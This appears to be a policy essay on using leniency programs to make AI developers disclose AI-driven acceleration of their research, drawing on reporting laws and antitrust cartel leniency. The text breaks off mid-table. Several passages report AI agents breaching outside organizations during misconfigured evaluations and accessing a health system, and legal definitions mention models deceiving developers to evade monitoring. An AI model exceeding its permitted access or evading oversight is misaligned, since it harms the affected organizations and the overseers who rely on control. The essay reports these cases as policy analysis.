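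Speedup figures depend heavily on where a company starts counting. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how, in April, Anthropic estimated its trend from different starting points. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, the index's growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a speedup of 1.86 times. If it changed with Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

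The choice of test also matters, because a company that picks its own index can to some extent determine whether it shows acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A fourth metric, based on a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had little early data for it.

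The clearest known case of understatement is Anthropic's August risk report. METR read both the public and private versions and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Exaggeration is easier to find. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were around 12 times as productive with AI as without it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort.

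### Finding what a company left out

An auditor can check a figure by repeating the count, but proving that nothing is missing is much harder. A company could hand over accurate logs for nine of its ten research projects and leave out the tenth, and every number in its report would still be correct.

Compute accounting is a partial solution, because chips leave records outside the company, in purchase orders, cloud invoices and electricity bills. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips. Over a 90-day quarter they could run for 432 million chip-hours, or about 367 million after a 15 percent allowance for idle time and repairs. If the company reports 160 million for customers, 110 million for training and 50 million for experiments, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 47 million. If the company says that more of its chips were idle, the auditor could check the power bills, because idle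 chips use less electricity.

This method finds missing computing but does little to detect mislabeled computing. A company could record its research agents' work as "evaluation", and the totals would still add up. Auditors would need to inspect a sample of the jobs, perhaps with the automatic classifiers that Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest for tagging workloads. They would also need to check payments, in case the company rents chips through someone else.

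A truthful report has to cover the whole company. On August 7, OpenAI imposed extra security restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the research training that OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59.2 percent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. A report on Astra alone would have suggested that this research had slowed sharply, although the total computing allocated to it had barely changed.

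In its work at Anthropic, METR could compare public claims with private data and include models that no customer had seen. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know the evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. Giving an authority the full version as a confidential report would avoid most of this problem.

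METR was also there by invitation. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. A company with something to hide could refuse such a visit or choose what the visitors saw.

Embedded auditors, who work inside a company for long periods, would be harder to mislead. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring something similar. They compare it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants and to the work of the federal agency that supervises national banks. Someone who reads the company's messages every week has a fair chance of noticing a project that never appears in its reports. But embedded auditors may grow sympathetic to their hosts over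 the years, and a secretive company can still keep them out of a small team's channels. An employee who knows about the missing project may be more likely to expose it, especially if the law provides a reward for the information.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for the most sensitive figures, possibly with industry-wide aggregates. Aggregates protect companies less well when the industry is small. If three developers devote 10, 20 and 60 percent of their computing to internal research agents, the published average is 30 percent. The company at 60 percent can work out that its two rivals average only 15 percent and that it is far ahead, while the public sees a moderate number and can't tell that one company is an outlier. The authority would need each company's own figures, both to see such differences and to reward individual companies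 for honest reporting.

### When a company would have to report

A report also needs a trigger, the event that obliges a company to make it. Suppose a law said this:

> A developer must report within 30 days if two conditions are met. First, the scores of its best models, released or not, on an index chosen by the authority have risen at least twice as fast over the past 12 months as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Second, the developer's own use of AI caused at least half of the increase.

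Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is a good test case. METR estimated that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which easily meets the second condition. Whether the company meets the first depends on how officials interpret the word "twice".

| Measure of Anthropic's speedup | Value | Would a twofold trigger apply? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimate on Anthropic's index | 1.9 | No |
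| Lower end of METR's confidence interval | 1.5 | No |
| Upper end of METR's confidence interval | 2.8 | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 | No |
| Only the part of the speedup that METR attributes to AI | about 1.7 | No |
| Employees' own estimates in Slack polls | about 12 | Yes |

The fifth row adds 80 percent of the 0.9 increase in METR's central estimate to a baseline of 1, which gives 1.72. Anthropic's lawyers could in good faith use four of the six measures to justify not reporting, and a regulator could use the other two to demand a report.

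A similar disagreement has arisen over a real threshold. Chan, Padarath and colleagues write that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, sets a threshold that is reached when two years of 2018–2024 progress are compressed into one. According to thezvi, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote after METR's assessment that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked to have been crossed already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

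One fix would be to require a report unless the developer can show, with 95 percent confidence, that its speedup is below two. Anthropic would then have to report, because the interval reaches 2.8. Companies would also have a reason to measure carefully, since a narrower interval might exempt them. Companies with poor data would file some unnecessary reports, but this matters less if the reports are confidential and the rule covers only the few developers at the frontier.

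A vaguer trigger would be easier to write but harder to enforce. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, sets its "High" threshold for self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024. Suppose a law required companies to report any "significant acceleration". Some employees would consider a 1.5-fold speedup significant, others would call it noise, and the lawyers could sensibly advise waiting for better data. Nobody would have lied, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that the company had knowingly hidden anything. A company unsure whether it had broken the rule would also have little reason to seek leniency. A company might also avoid running the calculation, because it can't conceal a result it doesn't have. Any trigger therefore needs a duty to measure on fixed dates.

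An exact trigger is easier to enforce but also easier to game. A company at 1.9 times could delay testing its next model, train it to be good at things the index doesn't cover, or shift computing to a class of models outside the rule. The chosen number may also miss the important change. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a day, and automating a step makes it instant. Automating the fifth step cuts the project from six days to five, while automating the ninth cuts it from two days to one, which doubles the pace. Each adds ten points to the share of automated work, so a trigger based on that share would treat them alike. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn of this kind of jump, and Chan, Winter and colleagues concede that precisely defining the start of an intelligence explosion is left to future work.

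A law could combine the two kinds of trigger. Companies would take several exact measurements every quarter, on tests that the authority periodically changes, and would face penalties for missing or false results. Under a broader clause, they could also report any other sign of sharp acceleration, with no penalty for having judged it wrongly. A company at 1.9 times could then report before it had to, and claim whatever reward the law gives for reporting early.

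## What the law already requires, and what silence costs

A company that uses AI to speed up its own research usually breaks no law by doing so, which leaves no offense for an authority to forgive. Before an authority can offer leniency for hidden acceleration, a law has to require companies to report it and penalize those that don't. Without such a law, if a state attorney general promised not to punish developers that confessed to secretly doubling their research pace, they would have no reason to come forward, because keeping the secret was legal.

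Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that make the largest developers tell authorities about the dangers of their most advanced models. The laws cover some internal deployment. A developer that files a false report, or none, can face a fine, which an authority could in principle reduce. But none of the laws requires a developer to report how fast its research is going.

### California's SB 53

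The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" they choose.

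The Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Faster research does not count by itself. A company whose research had tripled in speed could assess its internal systems, honestly conclude that no such incident was foreseeable, and send the state a summary that did not mention the speedup.

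Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of these incidents involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A research agent that sabotaged its developer's monitoring might therefore count as a critical safety incident, but one that followed instructions and worked ten times as fast as a person would not.

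SB 53 can still cover acceleration through a company's own commitments, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework commits the company to extra safeguards once AI doubles the company's pace of development, skipping them violates the law, and an authority could offer leniency to a company that reported the violation. However, the company writes the framework and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Penalizing broken commitments also gives companies a reason to commit to less.

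SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer that knowingly understated its speedup to argue that its internal systems were safe might break this rule. Giving investors the same false figure without any claim about risk probably would not violate SB 53.

California protects the internal-use summaries well. The state's public records act does not apply to them, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. A developer therefore has little to fear from filing one, but the requirement is weak because the summary has to contain so little.

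### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it follows much of the California law but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. Large developers must send that office confidential quarterly summaries of their internal-use assessments, as they do in California. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, they must also register by filing a statement of their identity, and in some cases their ownership, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. New York will therefore know which companies its law covers, but not which systems they run internally.

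Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in the summer of 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the same quarterly summaries, which go to the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Incident reports go to both that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The new requirement is an annual audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such mandate for large AI developers in the country.

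The audit tests compliance with the law, so an auditor would not necessarily measure the pace of research but could compare the company's summaries with its records. The state might learn less than the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the audit report before publishing it, and it sends officials the redacted copy. It keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

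Published accounts of Illinois's frontier AI safety law disagree on when its duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for the core reporting duties, while the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives that date only for the audits. A company that thought the duties had not yet started would have no reason to admit to a missed report.

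### How internal systems slip through

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how the EU, California, New York and a proposed federal law treat systems that a company uses only internally. It finds that regulators borrowed their approach from product safety, where a company develops a product, tests it and then puts it on the market. A model that helps build its successor may never reach the market, and it is already useful to the company while still in development.

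In California and New York, a large developer's framework must explain how it reviews risk before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither state defines the word, which could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on the results. A model may start as one team's experiment in March and write most of the company's code by August without anyone ever deciding to use it extensively.

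The revised version of *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it every day, connecting it to new tools and changing how staff use it. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company sets its own criteria for which changes matter and can treat each one as too small to disclose. The next quarterly summary will cover the system, but the state does not receive the test results behind that summary.

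Regulators could ask for more detail if they knew what to ask for. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as releasing the model from the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill, and officials would not know to request anything unless an insider told them or the company eventually released the system.

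Kwon and Casper suggest tying legal duties to what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it for consequential work, or to a mechanical threshold, such as the total computing it uses while running. A company could easily dispute whether work is consequential. A regulator could check a computing threshold, but it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Kwon and Casper also see penalties and voluntary incentives as complementary, because penalties can secure a minimum of disclosure and incentives can encourage companies to disclose more. The minimum currently required does not include disclosure of acceleration.

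### The EU's harder question

The EU AI Act may reach further into internal use than the state laws, but its text is ambiguous. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the possible readings. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and research agents, it mentions only "placing on the market", so a developer could argue that a model it never sells falls outside the Act.

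Pistillo's answer depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model can do little research on its own, so the company has to connect it to code, computers and data, which makes it part of a system. Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A working research agent would then bring its underlying model under the Act.

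The Act also exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research and development, and a company automating AI research might try to use this exemption. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because the Act separately mentions "product-oriented" research. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small, controlled laboratory work differently from research that improves a product or its manufacture. On this reading, a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior is exempt, while a system that improves the company's training methods is covered. He admits the comparison is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but still scientific, so scale is a doubtful test, and purpose alone may not separate the two kinds of research clearly.

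Recital 97 also states that developers' obligations should not apply to a model they use for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses nearly the same test to explain which internal uses count as placing a model on the market. If research agents build the next model a company sells, the Commission has a good argument that their work is essential to a product. The argument is weaker against a company that keeps each new model to itself, so the most secretive developer may have the best claim to be exempt. The Commission's reading is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

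"Own use" must also take place in the EU, though the Act covers systems abroad if their output is used there. Pistillo's example is a foreign developer whose automated research produces results for its European staff. An American company that kept both the agents and their results in the United States would have a much stronger case that the Act doesn't apply to it. Kwon and Casper treated the boundary for internal use as unclear in the first version of their paper, but in the revised version they follow Pistillo and conclude that the Act would cover most internal general-purpose models that companies put to operational use.

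A covered developer must tell the Commission more than it would have to tell California. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations in training, so the notice can be due before release. Most of the detail is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but CSET explains that regulators will presume that those who follow it comply with the Act. As Pistillo notes, the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced models. For each model, signatories must report how they use it to develop other models and outline how they plan to improve it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

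These are the closest existing rules to a duty to report acceleration, but they concern plans and uses, and a signatory could satisfy them without giving any figure for its pace. Timing is another limitation. The report is due before the company places the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect the Commission to receive mainly the company's general safety framework. Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

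### The price of saying nothing

The table compares what the four regimes do with internal use and what a violation can cost. The penalties are maximums for each violation.

| Law | Reports on internal use | Who receives them | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally quarterly | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from the public records act | $1 million |
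| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential, but the office may share reports within government | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same, plus an annual audit of compliance | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Company may redact the published audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
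| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety framework; model report if the company places the model on the market | European Commission's AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's penalties were originally ten times as high. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a first violation could have cost a developer $10 million and each later one $30 million before legislators amended the law.

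These sums are tiny beside the revenue of a leading developer. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $124,000 a minute. At that rate, the company earns California's maximum fine in about eight minutes and New York's fine for a repeated violation in about 24. It would earn the $30 million that New York abandoned in four hours. The EU's maximum would be about $1.95 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

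A company that skipped four quarterly summaries might face four state fines. SB 53 does not specify how a court should count a failure that continues for months. If each day were a new violation, a year without reporting would bring fines of up to $365 million, or two days of revenue at the same rate.

A fine this small barely changes the earlier reporting calculation. With a $10 billion secret and a 10 percent chance of detection, a $1 million fine lowers the share of the secret's value that the company would need to keep after reporting from 90 percent to 89.999 percent. A promise to waive the fine would matter even less, because the company would be giving up a valuable secret to avoid a small fine it would probably never face.

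Developers risk more than fines. The federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, even though Congress had passed no federal AI law. That is a far stronger sanction than any state attorney general has. But a developer might fear the same treatment after an honest report, and a state offering leniency could not promise that federal officials would leave the company alone.

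In the EU, a leniency program could forgive substantial liability. But according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office starts with technical dialogue and uses its formal powers if that fails. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models only since August 2, 2026, so executives have almost no record from which to estimate the risk of a fine.

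### Bills before Congress

In mid-October 2026, the federal scheme for frontier models was still voluntary, and Congress was out of session until after the midterm elections. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the scheme as the product of an executive order. Several bills would go further, and one mentions acceleration directly.

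Congressman Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. According to his announcement in the Gladewater Mirror, the Department of Commerce would designate the models that pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Reportable events would include evidence that a model "can autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI systems". If a model could improve itself autonomously, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours.

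This would create the duty that leniency needs, but a company could often argue that it did not apply. The test concerns what a single model can do, so a company could be moving twice as fast without having a model that meets it. The word "autonomously" is also open to interpretation. Anthropic says that people supervise even the research work that Claude leads, so its lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company had nothing to report. Commerce would write more detailed thresholds after consulting developers and others, and those might settle the question.

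The bill also has the problem that Kwon and Casper found in the Senate proposal. Commerce must designate a model before its developer has to report on it, and officials may not know that an internal model exists. They could avoid this by designating a whole class of models, such as all those above a certain amount of training compute. The seven days also start only on discovery, so if a company has no duty to measure, that period might never begin.

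According to Moran's announcement, the bill would protect sensitive information and let companies file an early report and correct it later, which would help an honest company whose first estimate turned out to be wrong. The announcement mentions no penalty. Without one, the bill would impose a duty on companies, but there would be no punishment for a leniency program to waive.

Anthropic has drafted a bill called the AEGIS Act. CNA's report, which relies on Politico, says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to block a model, and no other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Independent evaluators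 would assess each developer periodically and, if they found such a risk, tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

A tenfold speedup in a company's research would therefore not, by itself, give an evaluator reason to alert Commerce. The limit on the government's powers could still encourage companies to be frank, because they would know that an alarming report could not easily lead to a shutdown. The limit would also suit Anthropic, which Washington had forced to suspend its models only months earlier.

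Anthropic's proposals would also cover some companies that the state laws might treat as small. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The spending test matters for secrecy because a well-funded company that sold almost nothing and used its best systems only for research could stay below California's revenue threshold for years.

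The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passed it without an equivalent to the quarterly summaries, it could remove one of the few existing duties to report on internal use. On November 5, Baker Botts still described it as an early, private draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House in the summer.

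### What companies disclosed without a pardon

Two disclosures in 2026 show how companies behave without an offer of leniency. Both concerned security incidents, so neither is direct evidence of how a company would handle information about its own acceleration.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some of them as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. At least three months passed between the earliest of these tests and the disclosure. Legal deadlines generally run from discovery, however, and Anthropic may have discovered the breaches some time after the tests, since a company can easily miss a misconfigured test.

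OpenAI learned in August of an incident involving access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reported it to the government on September 10. The delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August the company learned of it. A 10-day delay would meet California's 15-day limit for critical incidents but not New York's 72-hour limit, which was not yet in force. A 40-day delay would miss both.

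Neither deadline clearly applied. Baker Botts notes that the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. Under SB 53, California's AI law, breaking into someone else's computers is reportable only if it causes harm on that scale, causes death or injury through a loss of control, or involves a model deceiving its own developer in a sufficiently dangerous way. The companies probably disclosed more than SB 53 required, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may have required a report.

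Both companies had good reasons besides conscience to come forward. The organizations that Anthropic's models breached and the operators of Medicare might have found the intrusions themselves. Hugging Face had already found an attack on its systems and announced it on July 16, two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure. OpenAI then traced that attack to its own agents. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. By September OpenAI also knew how badly it would look if another victim made the announcement first.

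Outsiders also can't tell from the two cases how many other incidents companies noticed and kept quiet. A company has even less reason to disclose acceleration quickly, because there is no victim who might find traces of it and announce it first. Anthropic and OpenAI chose when to release the year's most detailed figures on acceleration, which they published in September. Current laws set no deadline for a developer to disclose that its research has doubled in speed.

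## Antitrust leniency: rewarding the first cartel member to confess

Antitrust authorities also look for misconduct that only the people involved can see. A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, and buyers who overpay rarely find out why. Since 1993, the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department has promised not to bring criminal charges against the first cartel member that comes forward and meets its conditions. That company then helps the Division prosecute the others.

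### How a company earns leniency

Leniency covers only price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation, according to the Justice Department's *Leniency Policy*. *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors, describes two types. Type A is for a company that reports before the Antitrust Division has begun an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. Type B is mainly for a company that comes forward later, provided the Division doesn't yet have evidence likely to convict it. In a Type B case, the Division also considers whether leniency would be unfair to others, given the applicant's role, criminal history and timing.

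Only one company in each cartel can get leniency. A few hours may decide which one, so the Division gives out markers, which hold a company's place in line while it investigates itself. To get a marker, the company's lawyers must name their client, say they have found some evidence of a criminal antitrust violation, and identify the product and the general nature of the conduct. If lawyers for a car-parts maker find suspicious emails on Monday and get a marker on Tuesday, a rival that calls on Wednesday can't get one for the same conspiracy, even if its evidence is better.

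The parts maker must then supply enough information to earn a conditional leniency letter. The Division normally issues the final letter only after it has finished its investigation and any prosecutions, so the company has a reason to keep cooperating for years.

The company must also have reported promptly after discovering the cartel. The Antitrust Division added this condition in 2022. The Justice Department announced the change in *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*. Without the condition, a company could prepare a confession and submit it only if investigators came close.

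The company itself has to confess, and isolated confessions by a few managers don't count. It must make its best efforts to compensate victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance program. A company that coerced others into the cartel, or clearly led or originated it, does not qualify.

Leniency also protects individuals. Under Type A, the Division won't charge the company's current directors, officers and employees if they cooperate fully. Under Type B, it can choose whether to protect them. The Division typically seeks prison terms for people convicted of antitrust crimes, so a manager who faces prison may push the company to confess to get this protection.

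Victims can still sue a company that receives leniency. Cartel members in the United States normally owe three times the damage they caused, but a 2004 law limits a leniency applicant's liability to the actual damage (Lapenta, 2023, *The future of leniency programmes*). An applicant whose overcharges cost its customers $30 million would owe $30 million instead of $90 million.

The European Commission can grant full immunity from fines to the first applicant and reduce the fines of later ones. According to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), the Commission grants markers at its discretion and only to companies seeking immunity. A company that coerced others can't get immunity but may still earn a reduction. Under EU law, other cartel members are jointly liable for all the harm, but the company with immunity normally compensates only its own direct and indirect purchasers, and pays other victims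 only if the remaining members can't. Courts hearing damages claims may not order anyone to disclose the immune company's leniency statement.

### Why each member fears being second

Without leniency, a cartel member that confesses brings punishment on itself. Leniency spares the first member to confess, and that member's confession exposes the others to severe penalties.

Suppose firms A and B have fixed prices, and each expects another $40 million in profit if neither confesses. The authority has a 20 percent chance of finding the cartel without a confession, in which case it fines each firm $100 million. Assume the firms keep their profit even if the authority catches them, and nobody sues. If both stay silent, each expects to gain 40 − 0.2 × 100, or $20 million. If only A confesses, the cartel ends, A pays nothing and B pays the $100 million fine. If both rush to confess, each has an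 even chance of arriving first, so each expects to lose $50 million.

| Payoffs in $ millions (A, B) | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 20, 20 | −100, 0 |
| **A confesses** | 0, −100 | −50, −50 |

Both firms staying silent is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its choice alone. If A is sure that B will stay silent, A prefers $20 million to nothing. But both confessing is also an equilibrium. If A is sure that B will confess, A prefers an expected loss of $50 million to a certain loss of $100 million.

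A will rarely be sure whether B will confess. If q is the chance that B confesses, silence is worth 20 − 120q to A and confession is worth −50q, so confession is better once q exceeds 20/70, or about 29 percent. The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo, who helped develop the theory of leniency, stressed this fear of being second to confess. A cartel can be profitable for all its members and still break up because they don't trust each other enough. For example, A's managers might hear that B has hired antitrust lawyers, and B's managers might wonder how A will react.

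A firm has more reason to confess when the authority is more likely to find the cartel unaided. If that likelihood rises from 20 to 30 percent, a 17 percent chance of betrayal is enough to make A confess. If it exceeds 40 percent, silence is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would confess even if it trusted the other completely.

Offering a discount to the second firm that confesses can weaken the race to be first. If B could wait, learn that A had confessed, and still get 30 percent off its fine by confessing next, it would pay $70 million instead of $100 million. Each firm could then tolerate a 36 percent chance of betrayal instead of 29 percent. In return, the authority gets a second witness.

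### When leniency makes a cartel cheaper to run

Overly generous leniency can encourage collusion, just as it encouraged discharges in the factory example. Companies might plan to fix prices now and confess if the authority investigates. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, weighed this danger against the gain in enforcement.

For example, suppose the authority investigates half of all cartels, convicts 60 percent of those it investigates, and fines each member $100 million. A member expects to pay 0.5 × 0.6 × $100 million, or $30 million. Now suppose the authority halves the fine for every member that confesses after an investigation opens, and all of them do. The authority now convicts every cartel it investigates, but a member expects to pay only 0.5 × $50 million, or $25 million. A company that stands to gain $27 million from collusion would have stayed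 out of the cartel before, but now it joins.

The authority can recover the lost deterrence if confessions shorten its cases and free staff to open more of them. If it then investigates 65 percent of cartels, the expected fine rises to $32.5 million. Motta and Polo found that the gain in enforcement outweighs the effect of making collusion cheaper if the authority sets its policy optimally. Restricting leniency to one company also helps, since the members can't all count on receiving it.

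### What happened when authorities tried it

Economists cannot count undiscovered cartels, so they have had to judge leniency by the ones authorities discover. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used every indictment and information report (another kind of formal charge) that the US authorities issued in cartel cases over a 20-year period spanning the 1993 reform. According to Lapenta, he found that discoveries jumped immediately after the reform and then quickly fell back to their earlier level. The result held after he allowed for the business cycle, the Division's budget and the size of its fines.

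Miller interpreted the rise as better detection and the fall as better deterrence. Suppose there are 100 cartels and the authority finds 10 percent of them each year. If leniency raises that rate to 16 percent, the authority finds 16 in the first year. If it later finds only 10 a year at the same rate, about 63 cartels must remain. But discoveries could also fall because companies got better at preventing confessions, or because the authority stopped looking as hard. As Lapenta points out, the method also assumes that discovered cartels resemble undiscovered ones.

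The evidence from Europe is weaker. Steffen Brenner's 2009 study found no sign that the Commission's first leniency program, which began in 1996, had made collusion harder. His data ran from 1990 to 2003, so they could show little about an important revision to the program in 2002.

Leniency often seems to help authorities prove cartels more than discover them. The economists Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90 percent of leniency applications to the Antitrust Division came after it had opened an investigation. This fits the payoff table, because an investigation makes each firm think it is more likely to be caught and that another firm is more likely to confess.

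Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because researchers see every agreement. Participants play competing firms for money, and some groups can confess in return for leniency. These experiments, including one by Maria Bigoni and colleagues in 2012, generally find that fewer cartels form under leniency. Some also find that the remaining cartels charge higher prices, perhaps because only groups whose members strongly trust each other still collude. Students choosing prices on a screen don't face prison or lawsuits, so the experiments test the logic of a race to confess better than they predict how a large company would behave.

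### Why applications fell after 2015

Authorities came to depend on confessions. All but two of the European Commission's cartel decisions between 2006 and 2017 began with an applicant for immunity, according to a review that Lapenta cites. But across 51 jurisdictions, the yearly total of applications fell by 65 percent between 2015 and 2021. The pandemic made the fall worse, but the average number of applications was already 42 percent lower in 2019 than in 2015.

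The recovery since then has been uneven. Applications rose from 201 in 2021 to 248 in 2022, according to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. They rose 58 percent in 2023 and fell 20 percent in 2024. Combined, the OECD's yearly changes, which exclude the United States, imply that the 2024 total was a little under two thirds of the 2015 level.

Leniency programs have done better in Europe. A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024* reports that a senior Commission official said in October 2024 that European applications had risen for the fourth year running. France's competition authority reported average growth of 45 percent a year since 2020, according to LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure* (2026).

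Private lawsuits are a common explanation for the decline. A company that gets immunity from fines still has to pay its victims, and it may be the first they sue. It usually has little reason to appeal the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against it while the other members are still appealing. A 2014 EU directive made such lawsuits easier to bring. Kmiecik, Burton and Gordley (2025), in *Cartels 2025*, suggest that the novelty of the lawsuits mattered, because companies could not predict how the litigation would develop.

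The size of the effect depends on how much the confessor's damages differ from everyone else's. The table below adds damages of $30 million per firm to the earlier example. It shows how likely A must think B is to confess before A does better by confessing too.

| Damages rule | Chance of betrayal that makes confession pay |
|---|---|
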